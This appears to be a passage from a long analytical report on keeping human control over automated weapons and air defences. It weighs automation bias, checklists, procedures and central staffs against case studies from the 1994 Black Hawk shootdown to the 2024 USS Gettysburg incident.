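Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, who found that explanations of a machine's advice can make misplaced trust more likely when they are simplistic or take a lot of mental effort, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best encouraged users to verify the advice for themselves.

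An explanation that repeats the software's reasoning gives the user nothing new to check. Suppose an officer's screen labels an aircraft "hostile" and lists the reasons as "fast, descending, no civilian code." If the software has misread the altitude, the explanation contains the same mistake and makes the label more convincing. A graph of the aircraft's recorded altitude over the last minute would let the officer see that it was climbing. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang similarly added video frames from a drone's camera to their display so that the operator could see what the drone had detected.

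### Training and accountability

In a study of two-person crews and people working alone, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, but not omission errors, in which they miss problems the machine fails to flag. People who have learned to be suspicious can check each recommendation as it comes, but they would have to check everything else constantly, without prompting, to catch what the machine missed.

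Two-person crews missed events and followed wrong advice as often as individuals did. Armies that require two people to approve a target may therefore gain less protection than they expect, particularly if both reviewers see the same recommendation and each assumes that the other has checked it. Cummings describes a related effect, social loafing, in which people take less responsibility for a task when they share it. She suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision. Two reviewers who recorded their judgments separately might do better, but the crew experiment does not show whether they would.

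Making people answer for their decisions has had mixed results. Cummings reports a simulator experiment in which participants who had to justify their performance made fewer errors of both kinds. But when Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried this with professional pilots, it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though that may only mean that careful pilots also feel responsible. Pilots also tended to remember confirming signs that had not been there, so an inquiry should be wary of operators' later accounts of whether they checked.

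Training also cannot fix a badly designed interface. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from a comparison of Airbus and Boeing that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue more broadly that the term "over-reliance" can suggest the wrong diagnosis, and that training and new procedures do not address every cause of the behaviour it describes.

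### Showing doubt, or showing no advice

A machine that reports its uncertainty can help a supervisor focus on the recommendations most likely to be wrong. Suppose that 15 of the 20 errors in the earlier example are among 100 recommendations that the software marks as doubtful. A supervisor who studies only those can spend ten times as long on each and could catch most of the errors. However, the supervisor is then even less likely to check the other five. The drone display that explained only low-confidence decisions has the same weakness.

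The cadets paid attention to whether their adviser was described as extensively tested. This could not have made them more accurate, because in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Their response is still encouraging, because it shows that some people will use information about reliability, but a manufacturer could mislead them by overstating how reliable a system is.

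Designers can also leave out the recommendation and show only the information behind it. Cummings and Guerlain describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on an aircraft. Pilots with a decision aid did better than pilots without one when its advice was accurate, and worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that an aid show the state of the aircraft instead of instructions for the pilot, unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

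No real system is perfectly reliable, so taken literally this would rule out almost all advice, including advice that is better than most people's judgment. A better test seems to be how common and how serious the errors are. The approach helps most when people can interpret the information themselves, as when choosing among a few missiles, and much less when software has searched millions of phone records and the reviewer cannot practically repeat the search.

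### Deciding first

A supervisor can also form a judgment before seeing the machine's. This requires active thought, which should counter the passive watching that Endsley describes. It also creates a record of disagreements between the person and the machine that someone can examine.

Participants in the aircraft, drone-strike and pathology experiments all made their own decision before seeing the machine's advice. The aircraft and pathology studies found fairly low rates of automation bias, but in the drone simulation most people changed their answer when the robot disagreed. Deciding first therefore seems to offer little protection against wrong advice when people have weak grounds for their decision. None of the three experiments had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much the order matters. Deciding first could also encourage algorithm aversion, because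 it gives people an answer of their own to defend.

The main drawback is time, because a person must fully judge every case. A reviewer with 1,000 targets a day could do this for a random sample and use the results to estimate how often the software is wrong. An air-defence officer with 13 seconds to decide about a missile probably cannot assess the track, read the recommendation and then reconsider.

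## Whether checklists and mandatory procedures are enough

An officer who has 13 seconds to decide cannot reason through much, so armed forces do some of the reasoning in advance and write down the result. A checklist gives the steps to take or conditions to confirm at a set moment, such as before a launch. A drill is a response a crew has practised until they can carry it out almost without thinking. A standing procedure is a written way of doing a recurring task that applies until someone changes it. A rule of engagement is an order from higher command about when and against whom units may use force. It limits a decision but usually leaves the crew to work out whether the facts meet its conditions.

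Officials have sometimes thought that explaining such rules before a mission is enough. Major Dawn Eflein's *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* quotes Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall, who wrote in 1993 that missions in support of UN peacekeeping had not required special training and that "pre-mission briefings are sufficient." In April 1994, American fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over Iraq shot down two American helicopters.

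### Tracking aircraft or agreeing on rules

American forces have two ways to keep aircraft, missiles and shells from hitting one another, and to keep air defences from firing at friendly aircraft. Positive control means directing units in real time by identifying and tracking them. Procedural control means keeping units safe by rules agreed beforehand, without real-time direction. (The "positive human control" that Pentagon policy requires of Patriot is a separate and vaguer idea.)

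Under positive control, a controller sees a helicopter on radar, confirms its identity and tells a missile battery not to fire at it. Under procedural control, the helicopter flies along an agreed corridor between 12:00 and 12:30, and the battery does not fire into the corridor during that time. The crew does not need to see the helicopter or speak to its pilot.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Airspace Control* (2014) describes procedural control as effective where there is little traffic and where positive control does not reach. It adds that radar and radio would ideally cover the whole area, because full positive control reduces risk the most. But positive control costs the most, and it fails if controllers lose track of aircraft or lose contact with them, so the doctrine requires a plan for switching to procedural control when this happens.

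The doctrine sets a stricter condition for airspace where fighters and missile batteries attack enemy aircraft at the same time. Under procedural control, every air-defence system there must be able to tell enemy, neutral and friendly aircraft apart. Otherwise, commanders should give the fighters and the missiles separate zones.

Separation works because it removes interactions, so nobody has to foresee them. In the earlier example of 100 systems, dividing them among ten zones would cut the number of pairs from 4,950 to 450 and raise the average time between harmful interactions from 20 hours to nine days. This assumes that every system stays in its zone.

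So the doctrine does not treat procedures as sufficient everywhere, and relies on them mainly where traffic is light, where they can keep units apart, or where nothing better is available. The last case is a problem in a major war because an enemy will try to jam radars and radios, so forces may have to fall back on procedures just when the sky is most crowded.

The U.S. Air Force warns in its doctrine that drones are difficult to detect and control by either method because they are small, fly low and give off weak electronic emissions. Some drones return to base if they lose their control link, so jamming fifty at once could send them all to the same place.

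### The argument for relying on procedures

The claim that procedures are enough depends on four premises:

1. Planners can list the dangerous situations in advance.
2. They can write down the right response to each.
3. Crews will recognise in time which situation they face.
4. Crews will then follow the procedure.

Procedures have advantages over judgment on the spot. Following a rule is usually faster than devising a response, and a written list does not depend on the memory of someone tired or frightened. Procedures also let units predict one another's behaviour. A battery commander who knows where friendly helicopters will fly can avoid hitting them even when the radios fail.

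Rules also make accountability easier, because an inquiry can compare what an officer did with what the rule required. Lawyers, engineers and other officers can criticise a rule months before anyone uses it, but they can examine an improvised decision only after it has been made.

### Checklists in surgery

Surgery provides some of the best evidence on checklists, because hospitals perform many similar operations and count the deaths. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a 19-item list in eight hospitals around the world. Staff paused at three points to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the rate of major complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent.

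A larger study, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014), found a much smaller effect. It compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after they adopted checklists. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which could easily be chance. The figures are compatible with no benefit, or with a reduction in deaths of up to about a fifth, but not with the near-halving in the earlier trial.

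One likely reason for the difference is how the hospitals introduced the checklist. In the 2009 trial, local teams introduced it and trained the staff. In Ontario, the provincial government made hospitals report publicly on whether they used one. Hospitals reported using one in nearly all operations, but a completed form does not show that the surgeon and nurses stopped and talked. Ontario's death rate was also lower to begin with, which left less room for improvement. And the 2009 trial compared each hospital only with its own earlier results, so other changes may have caused part of its larger effect.

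Surgery is in some ways a favourable case for checklists, because the team can usually pause before the first incision and no opponent is trying to make them misidentify the patient. If a mandatory checklist achieves little even there, a commander should not assume that ordering crews to complete one will make them carry out the checks.

### A thousand combinations

An air-defence crew might have to consider ten yes-or-no facts about an aircraft, such as whether it answers with a friendly code, whether it is in a civilian corridor, whether it is descending, and whether another battery is already firing at it. Ten such facts have 1,024 possible combinations (2¹⁰). A crew that practised each one for ten minutes would need about a month of full-time work. Twenty facts have more than a million combinations, which would take more than 80 years to practise at the same rate.

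This exaggerates the difficulty, because one rule can cover many combinations. If a friendly code always means "hold fire", a single rule covers all 512 combinations that include a friendly code. Ten facts that each have their own consequence need only ten rules.

The shortcut fails when the right response to one fact depends on another. Staying 80 metres from every object was a good rule for the drone boat in the US Navy's towing accident until someone tied the boat to one. Planners can easily write an exception for towing once they have thought of it. But only a few combinations of facts need exceptions, and planners often learn which ones from accidents.

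Planners can also write a rule for situations they have not imagined, telling the crew to stop and ask if anything seems odd. This addresses the problem of combinations better than a longer list does. But it works only if the crew notices that something is odd and can safely wait for a reply. A fighter pilot following a slow helicopter can often wait, while the crew of a ship about to be hit by a missile cannot.

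### Skill, rules and knowledge

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen studied people who run complicated industrial plants. In a 1983 paper, he distinguished three ways they act. Skill-based action is practised and automatic, like a pilot's small movements to hold a steady height. In rule-based action, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies its usual response, as when a crew hears a missile alarm and launches decoys. Knowledge-based action is necessary when no known rule fits. The person then has to use an understanding of how the system works to figure out what is happening and predict what each possible action would do.

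Drills build skills and checklists supply rules, but both help much less when systems combine in a way nobody foresaw, because nobody has written a rule for it. To save his boat, the captain in the towing accident would have had to realise within moments that the drone was manoeuvring to get away from him, and that releasing the rope might let the drone do so. Knowing the distance rule and the towing procedure separately would not have been enough for him to realise this.

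Knowledge-based reasoning is slow and often wrong, so it makes sense to replace it with rules wherever the rules work. But Bainbridge pointed out that automation tends to leave people with the cases designers could not specify. A crew trained only in procedures may therefore have trained mostly for work the software already does.

People can also apply a familiar rule to a situation that only looks familiar. This is especially dangerous because they do not feel confused, so they see no reason to stop and ask.

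### Two helicopters over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. TWZ's *Tragic Friendly Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* calls it the deadliest friendly-fire incident involving American military aircraft since the Cold War. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone that protected Kurds from Iraqi forces, and the helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser.

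An AWACS, a radar plane whose crew directs other aircraft, was flying nearby, so the operation had positive control as well as written procedures. The table is based on *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Fighters search the zone before other aircraft enter. | The helicopters were already there. |
| A daily order tells crews who will be flying and when. | Instead of flight times for the helicopters, it said "as required". |
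| Aircraft answer electronic queries with identification codes. | The F-15 pilots said they got no lasting friendly reply. |
| The AWACS crew identifies unknown aircraft. | The pilots twice reported unknown contacts. Nobody told them about the helicopters, although the AWACS crew knew that they had entered the zone. |
| Pilots identify a target by eye. | Each pilot made one pass and looked for two to four seconds. The leader mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters. |
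| The second pilot confirms the identification. | He reported seeing two helicopters but did not say that he could not identify them. |
| Pilots report unidentified aircraft to the air commander's representative on the AWACS. | They did not contact him. |

The last safeguard was a "stop and ask" rule. Officials told GAO that they had designed the order containing this rule to slow down a possible engagement and give commanders time to check. The representative could also stop an attack. About a week earlier, a representative had ordered F-15 pilots to break off from an Iraqi aircraft, and they had at first ignored him. The director of operations then told the fighter unit that the representative's word was final.

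On 14 April, the representative heard the pilots discussing the intercept. He later testified that he did not step in because he thought they had not yet committed to an attack and had no idea they would act so quickly. The accident board's legal adviser said the pilots had reason to believe the representative was listening. It seems the pilots could have taken his silence as consent while he was still waiting for them to ask. GAO cautions that a direct call might not have changed the outcome.

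The pilots had plenty of time to make one. The mission director told GAO the helicopters were so slow that the fighters could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and come back before the helicopters left the zone. The task force commander suspected that the pilots hurried partly because of their rivalry with F-16 pilots, two of whom were due to arrive 10 to 15 minutes later.

### How practice drifts from the rules

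Scott Snook, a US Army officer, used the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000) to develop the idea of practical drift, the slow movement of everyday practice away from written procedure. Planners write rules for an operation in which every unit depends closely on the others. Most of the time, the units hardly affect one another, so each adapts the rules to suit its own work. The adaptations save effort and nothing goes wrong. Then a rare situation makes the units depend on one another, and each expects the others to follow rules they stopped following long ago.

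Several of GAO's findings fit this account. Other Black Hawk pilots said that inside the zone they routinely used an identification code meant for outside it, and that nobody had told them this was wrong. The accident board's legal adviser thought reporting to the commander's representative "may not have been common practice". The operation had flown more than 50,000 hours over more than 1,000 days without a major accident, which gave people little reason to worry about such habits.

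However, the wrong code probably did not cause the shootdown, although the president of the accident board thought it had prevented a reply. A later Air Force analysis found that, with the settings the pilots described, the F-15s should have displayed some reply whatever code the helicopters used. The AWACS received the helicopters' codes for much of the seven minutes before the shootdown. Neither the accident board nor GAO could explain why the F-15s reportedly received no lasting reply on a separate secure channel.

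Drift also explains the pilots' failure to report less well than it explains the codes, because their unit had received a reminder only days before. Officials in the operation blamed poor discipline among F-15 pilots, and an Air Force task force blamed the performance of the AWACS crew and the two pilots. Leveson, Allen and Storey instead attribute the shootdown to inadequate control at every level of the organisation.

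These explanations are compatible. The pilots should have looked again, but the Army helicopter unit, the AWACS crew and the planners had made separate mistakes that more disciplined pilots could not have corrected. An official involved in the later investigations counted more than 130 mistakes.

The military responded by putting the helicopters' flight times in the daily order, fitting radios that let the helicopter crews talk to the fighters, and painting white stripes on the rotor blades. Three reviews produced more than 340 recommendations in total. Many were probably worthwhile, but adding rules does not prevent drift. Crews are likely to drift faster from rules that are numerous or badly suited to their work. Commanders also need to find out what units actually do, especially where one unit relies on another.

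### The embassy in Belgrade

The shootdown involved moving aircraft and a decision made in minutes. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an editorial in Technology and Society by a former Navy fighter pilot, contrasts it with the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, where the target was a building and planners should have faced much less uncertainty. An American bomber hit the embassy on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 people.

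The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency. According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), testimony by the agency's director, George Tenet, the error began in mid-April, when an intelligence officer had the headquarters' street address but needed its map coordinates. None of his three maps showed the building, so he estimated its position with a method that soldiers use to locate distant points on land, which is too imprecise for aiming bombs. The building he picked was the embassy, about 300 metres from the headquarters.

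CIA officials reviewed the proposal at three meetings, but nobody asked how the location had been found. The file contained no warning about the location, so reviewers at the military's European headquarters and in Washington assumed it was right. They checked the coordinates against a database, but an analyst had entered the same coordinates there, so the two were bound to agree. A check for embassies, hospitals and schools nearby found nothing because the databases still listed the Chinese embassy at its old address, four miles away.

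Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre (1999) said in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* that before approving a target, senior officers normally ask whether it is legitimate, how destroying it would affect the enemy, and how to limit unintended damage. They do not normally ask whether its location is correct, because they assume someone has already confirmed it.

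The reviewers were therefore much less likely to catch the error than the same number of independent reviewers would have been. If each of three reviews catches nine in ten wrong locations, and they fail independently, one wrong location in 1,000 gets past all three. If all three rely on the same database and miss the same errors, one in ten gets through. A fourth review using the same database would not help.

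One officer did notice the problem. He had come across the proposal by chance and remembered seeing years earlier that the headquarters was a block away. On 4 May, he telephoned an officer in Naples who was responsible for the target. That evening he found information that supported his memory, but he left for a training course before passing it on. When he returned on the afternoon of 7 May, he learned that the strike was planned for that night. He could not reach the same officer, and by the time he spoke to another, the aircraft was on its way. People in Europe recalled understanding him to mean that the building, even if it was not the headquarters, still belonged to the supply agency.

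Tenet said nobody knew it was an embassy, although the New York Times reported that many Chinese officials did not accept the official explanation. According to the American account, the officer came closest to preventing the strike by using knowledge that the reviews did not require.

Some of the relevant procedures did not exist at the time of the bombing, so it is not simple evidence against procedures. The CIA had no guidelines for officers who proposed targets. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999) reports that this was the only target the agency picked in the campaign. Hamre suggested that future files should state how the analyst had located the target, and he thought senior officers would have questioned this one if they had known how it was located. That seems a good rule, though it is easier to think of after the accident.

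Hamre also said that the system had worked for 99.9 per cent of targets, since this was the only one of about 900 that planners had placed in the wrong building. This strong record covers only one kind of error. He counted 30 incidents of unintended damage. Of the other incidents, three involved people identifying the wrong target, and investigators had not yet found the cause of 14.

### Where procedures stop

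Procedures could have made both accidents less likely. A rule could have required the pilots in the shootdown to wait for an explicit answer from the commander's representative rather than treat silence as permission. Another could have let any officer with a specific doubt about the bombing suspend the strike until someone resolved it. Suspending a strike would do little harm when the target is a building, but it could let a mobile missile launcher escape. The power to suspend would also need limits, since an officer can find some doubt about almost any target.

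Planners can write rules like these without foreseeing the particular fault. The rules require people to notice that something may be wrong and give them a way to stop. Commanders can test the rules by running exercises in which several units face a combination that none of them has practised, and checking whether anyone calls a halt.

Procedures become less reliable when planners cannot keep systems apart and crews cannot safely pause. Missiles, drones and friendly aircraft may have to use the same small area at once. An enemy can also learn and exploit the rules, for example by sending a drone down a corridor in which batteries hold their fire. Changing the corridor every few hours would make this harder, but a friendly unit that missed the change would be in danger.

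Designers can program some rules into the weapons, so crews cannot gradually stop following those rules. The weapon can still misidentify an aircraft or meet a combination of conditions that its designers overlooked. If that happens when there is no time to ask for help, the outcome depends on whether someone already watching understands the systems well enough to work out what they are doing.

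## Whether control needs a highly trained central staff

The crew of one battery can understand their own equipment well and still miss a danger that comes from another unit. A central staff, meaning officers at a headquarters who receive reports from every unit and can direct or stop any of them, might catch it. The argument for relying on such a staff has four premises:

1. Some harmful interactions are visible only from a place that sees all the systems.
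2. Recognising them takes diagnosis, because nobody has written a rule for them.
3. People can make that diagnosis only after long training.
4. The centre can find the problem and step in before the harm occurs.

The need for diagnosis and long training is a reason to have experts, but they could sit at each battery. A headquarters' wider view would be a reason to put them there instead, provided its staff can act on that view in time. Centralising also helps if experts are scarce. With three shifts, an army with 20 batteries has to train 60 experts to keep one on duty at each, but only 12 to keep four on duty at a headquarters.

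A wider view helps with some problems. Suppose a friendly jet flies out of one battery's radar coverage and into another's, where a data fault makes it appear as a new, unidentified aircraft. Someone looking at both batteries' screens could realise that it is the same aircraft. But a headquarters sees only what its sensors and units report, and Colonel Tony Behrens, a career US Army air-defence officer, writes that the American services struggle to make their air-defence systems, doctrine and organisations work together.

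### Two Patriot shootings

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the battery's crew believed they were under attack. Hawley notes that the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

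The British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in 2004. The Tornado had not answered the battery's identification query, probably because of a power failure. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were much broader than the threat from Iraq required, and the crew's training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The inquiry estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, whereas Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a figure of under ten seconds. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

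The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought this had limited what they knew about the airspace. The case therefore supports the argument for a central staff, since someone with more information might have recognised a jet on its way home.

The other shooting, on 2 April, killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The tactical director, an officer above the batteries, ordered the launchers to ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, this caused one launcher to fire at a false missile track. Near the end of the interceptor's flight, its own seeker picked out the jet. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain what they had engaged. By his count, Patriot made only 11 engagements in the war, including the two against friendly aircraft.

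The director held the sort of position the argument recommends, one level above the batteries and in charge of several. Yet he gave the order without thinking of the mode they were in. A headquarters therefore has to know how each weapon is set, as well as where every aircraft is. A display warning him that his order would release a missile might have helped more than another year of training and cost much less.

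### Why automation can require more training

Armies often expect automation to let them manage with less skilled people. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army put less experienced crews on Patriot and trained them less. Hawley thinks the crews needed more experience and training instead. An automated system tends to be more complicated than the one it replaces, and a person who has to step in must know how the software reaches its decisions as well as how to do the job. For example, a crew that supervises software must be able to recognise a ballistic missile, as it would if it classified aircraft by hand, and must also know what else the software might mistake for one, how interference affects the radar, and which settings allow the system to fire.

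Crews also get little practice at stepping in. In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, the commander at the Army's air-defence centre, asked researchers how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Before the war, the crews' training had aimed mainly to certify them for duty, and the Army judged it by whether they completed their drills correctly.

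Hawley recommends building operators' expertise over time through hands-on work with difficult cases, so that they learn when they can trust the system and when to look more closely. After 2003, the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added more oversight of firing decisions, and taught trainees how to query the system's classifications. But as of 2017 it had not made training much longer. During tests of new software, crews still made similar mistakes when events departed from the script.

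The length of a posting can matter as much as the quality of training courses. Suppose an operator needs three years at the console to become an expert. If the Army moves everyone after two years, it will never have an expert operator, however good its courses are. If it keeps people at the console for five years, about two-fifths of its operators will be experts at any time.

It is less clear how far this supports the argument for a trained staff. Hawley draws mainly on one weapon, whose automatic mode he had warned about in an unpublished paper in 1992, and he does not compare crews who trained for longer with those who trained for less. He also thinks his field can predict the kinds of error crews will make, but not when or how often. Instructors can still build exercises around those kinds of error.

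He is not confident that training would be enough, either. He writes that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous system, and that reliable supervision is in many respects an unreasonable thing to expect. Simulators help less than their supporters hope because extreme situations, where people most need the skill, are the hardest to train for. His evidence gives good reason to think that long training is necessary, but much weaker reason to think that a staff with such training would catch most errors.

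### The case for Aegis

Aegis crews seem to offer a better model than Patriot crews. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the two and argues that an organisation can build automation bias into its habits, since the Navy and the Army approached broadly similar technology in different ways. Scharre, who visited the Navy's Aegis training centre for *Army of None* (2018), reached a similar view. In his account, Aegis officers regard automation as a way to carry out the captain's decisions and choose among many settings to suit the situation, while the Army had taught Patriot crews to trust the machine.

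This comparison has obvious weaknesses. Patriot batteries in 2003 operated under airspace full of friendly aircraft, whereas a ship at sea often has fewer aircraft overhead. Aegis crews had also fought few air battles before 2023, so their record came partly from exercises, which tested them less than the later fighting in the Red Sea. And the Vincennes, which shot down an airliner in 1988, was an Aegis ship, although the Navy had many years to learn from that.

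### USS Gettysburg

Late on 21 December 2024 GMT, after midnight local time, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The carrier's aircraft had struck Houthi targets in Yemen that evening. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation.

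The crew of the cruiser Gettysburg had mistaken the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains that the ship served as the air-defence command for the whole strike group. Its officers were therefore supposed to have the wide view that a single unit lacks. The table shows what had happened to that view.

| Source of information | Its condition that night |
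|---|---|
| Link 16, the data link that shares positions among ships and aircraft | It had been unreliable for weeks, and it failed for about three hours that evening. |
| Electronic identification of friendly aircraft | It was not working, and the sailors on watch did not know. |
| The cruiser's main radar | The crew had reduced its coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shooting. |
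| A radar plane overhead | Its radar had problems. |
| The plan for the evening's flights | The cruiser had no part in the planning, and the carrier's air wing did not send its air-defence briefing to every unit. |
| Radio calls from returning aircraft | Some went unacknowledged. Observers on the cruiser thought that every friendly aircraft had landed. |

Commanders had also switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships, because the Houthis responded sooner than expected. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this surprised him, and he had called his superiors to voice concern.

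The investigation, which Task & Purpose quotes, found that other sailors on watch across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting. They did not give what the Navy calls forceful backup, which means speaking up firmly, even to a superior, to stop a mistake. It also found that they had trained and qualified in this.

The strike group's staff were also slow to react. At 11:25 p.m., a military lawyer on the staff noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as an enemy missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire. Both missiles had left the ship by 11:26, so a quick order could at best have stopped the second. But the delay would have mattered a great deal if the cruiser had kept firing.

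A central position, a capable system and qualified people were not enough, partly because the staff had hardly worked with the units they were directing. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. One official told investigators that their joint training had consisted of moving down a list, with no chance to find out what did not work and try something else. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the lack of integrated training and poor cohesion across the group as contributing causes. Training the central staff alone, however thoroughly, would not have given them practice with the units they directed.

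Investigators still held the captain responsible. They found that his decision to fire was neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information he had, that he had low situational awareness, and that his team could not help him regain it, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). The Navy had removed him from command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, added that he himself had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group. Adding a higher level of command does not help if that level also assumes the equipment works.

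The Navy has since spent more than $55 million on fixing Aegis faults, including one in the identification system that also affected other ships, and has started 15 training initiatives. The shootdown shows that the Navy's better habits can fail when data links are unreliable and units have trained apart. More than 30 American warships took part in the fighting, so this one incident is not evidence that Aegis crews are generally careless.

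### Three jets over Kuwait

A larger loss occurred during the 2026 war with Iran. On the morning of 2 March, local time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses.

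How it happened is less certain. Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles. Janes calls this claim uncorroborated. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* says it is unclear whether the American jets had their identification systems switched on.

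If the sources are right, a person in a fighter made the mistake, so the case is poor evidence about automated weapons. It does raise a difficulty for central control, because the aircraft belonged to two countries, each with its own chain of command, and a staff that sees all of one country's forces may not see its ally's.

### Perrow's dilemma

Even a staff with perfect information would have to decide how much freedom to give the units. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argued that the two properties he considered dangerous require opposite kinds of organisation.

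Tight coupling requires people to respond immediately and together. They cannot stop to debate, so someone at the centre has to decide and everyone else has to obey. Interactive complexity requires local discretion, because the people closest to the equipment are most likely to notice something odd and need the freedom to investigate it and depart from instructions. The examples in the table are Perrow's.

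| | Few unforeseen interactions | Many unforeseen interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Loose coupling** | Either arrangement works (most manufacturing) | Local discretion works best (a university) |
| **Tight coupling** | Central command works best (a dam) | The demands conflict (a nuclear plant) |

Perrow concluded that an organisation cannot fully meet both demands, because it cannot train the same people to obey instantly and to question what they are told.

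The order to the Patriot batteries on 2 April 2003 shows the conflict between questioning an order and acting on it quickly. An operator who replied, "We are in automatic mode, so that will fire a missile. Do you want that?" would have saved the F/A-18. If the missile track had been real, people might have died because of the delay caused by the same question. The operator could not have known beforehand whether the track was real.

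But the dilemma applies only when the same people must make the same decision under both pressures. Many decisions that matter in a battle are made earlier or at another level, and an organisation can centralise some of these and leave others to the units.

### Leaving the means to subordinates

In mission command, the main military tradition of local discretion, a commander's orders state the aim and leave the means to subordinates. An air-defence commander might tell a battery to protect a port until evening and explain that friendly jets will be landing nearby, without directing each shot. The battery can then carry on if the radio fails, and its officers know the purpose well enough to change the plan if the situation changes.

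Local initiative works best where units seldom endanger one another within seconds. An infantry company that takes a different route up a hill will probably not harm the company beside it before anyone can send a message. But an air defense battery that starts covering a different sector may fire on aircraft whose pilots expected to be safe there. Local initiative can therefore create the interactions that a central staff is supposed to catch. Commanders can limit this risk by setting a few boundaries centrally, such as zones and safe corridors, and leaving units free within them.

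Autonomous weapons add a further difficulty because they do not understand the purpose of an order. A lieutenant who knows that the aim is to protect a port can see that shooting down a rescue helicopter would not serve that aim. A weapon that attacks whatever meets its criteria cannot make that judgment, unless someone has turned the purpose into criteria that cover the case. Mission command can guide the people who set up and supervise the weapon, but they still have to supervise it.

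The organisational theorist Karl Weick argued that an organisation can reconcile central and local control by centralising the assumptions people work from, through training and shared experience, and then safely letting them decide separately. On this view, a highly trained central staff would be most useful as teachers, spending the months before a battle making sure that every crew understands how the others will behave. However, the crews would also share any mistakes in those assumptions.

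### Shifting authority in a crisis

Researchers who studied aircraft carriers thought their crews had partly escaped Perrow's dilemma. In quiet periods, the crew followed the normal chain of command. When the deck was busy, authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank, and even a junior sailor who saw a danger could halt flight operations.

Halting is less risky on a flight deck than in air defence, because a jet that cannot land can usually circle and try again, so a false alarm wastes fuel and some time. An air-defence crew that stops firing during an attack may lose the ship. The power to halt is still valuable when the attack is over or the target is doubtful, as it was when the Gettysburg fired on jets returning to their carrier.

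The Navy also uses command by negation, in which a subordinate commander acts without asking and the superior gives an order only to forbid something. This saves time, but it depends on the superior noticing mistakes and objecting quickly. On the night of the Gettysburg shooting, the officer in charge of the watch gave no such order for almost five minutes, even though someone had already objected over the radio.

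Hawley thinks Patriot units were not high-reliability organisations in 2003 and still were not in 2017. He adds that several organisations with the best records had to build their own subcultures, often against the habits of their parent institutions. An army that wanted highly reliable crews would probably have to exempt them from the normal rotation of postings and accept that they would sometimes challenge orders.

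### What a headquarters adds to the delay

Scharre defines a system's damage potential as the harm it could do before a person corrects it, which depends on how hazardous the task is and how long the correction takes. A headquarters may recognise a fault sooner than a crew would, but it adds the time needed for reports to arrive and orders to return. If a crew has 13 seconds to decide, needs five to report the situation and another three to receive an answer, headquarters has five seconds to decide.

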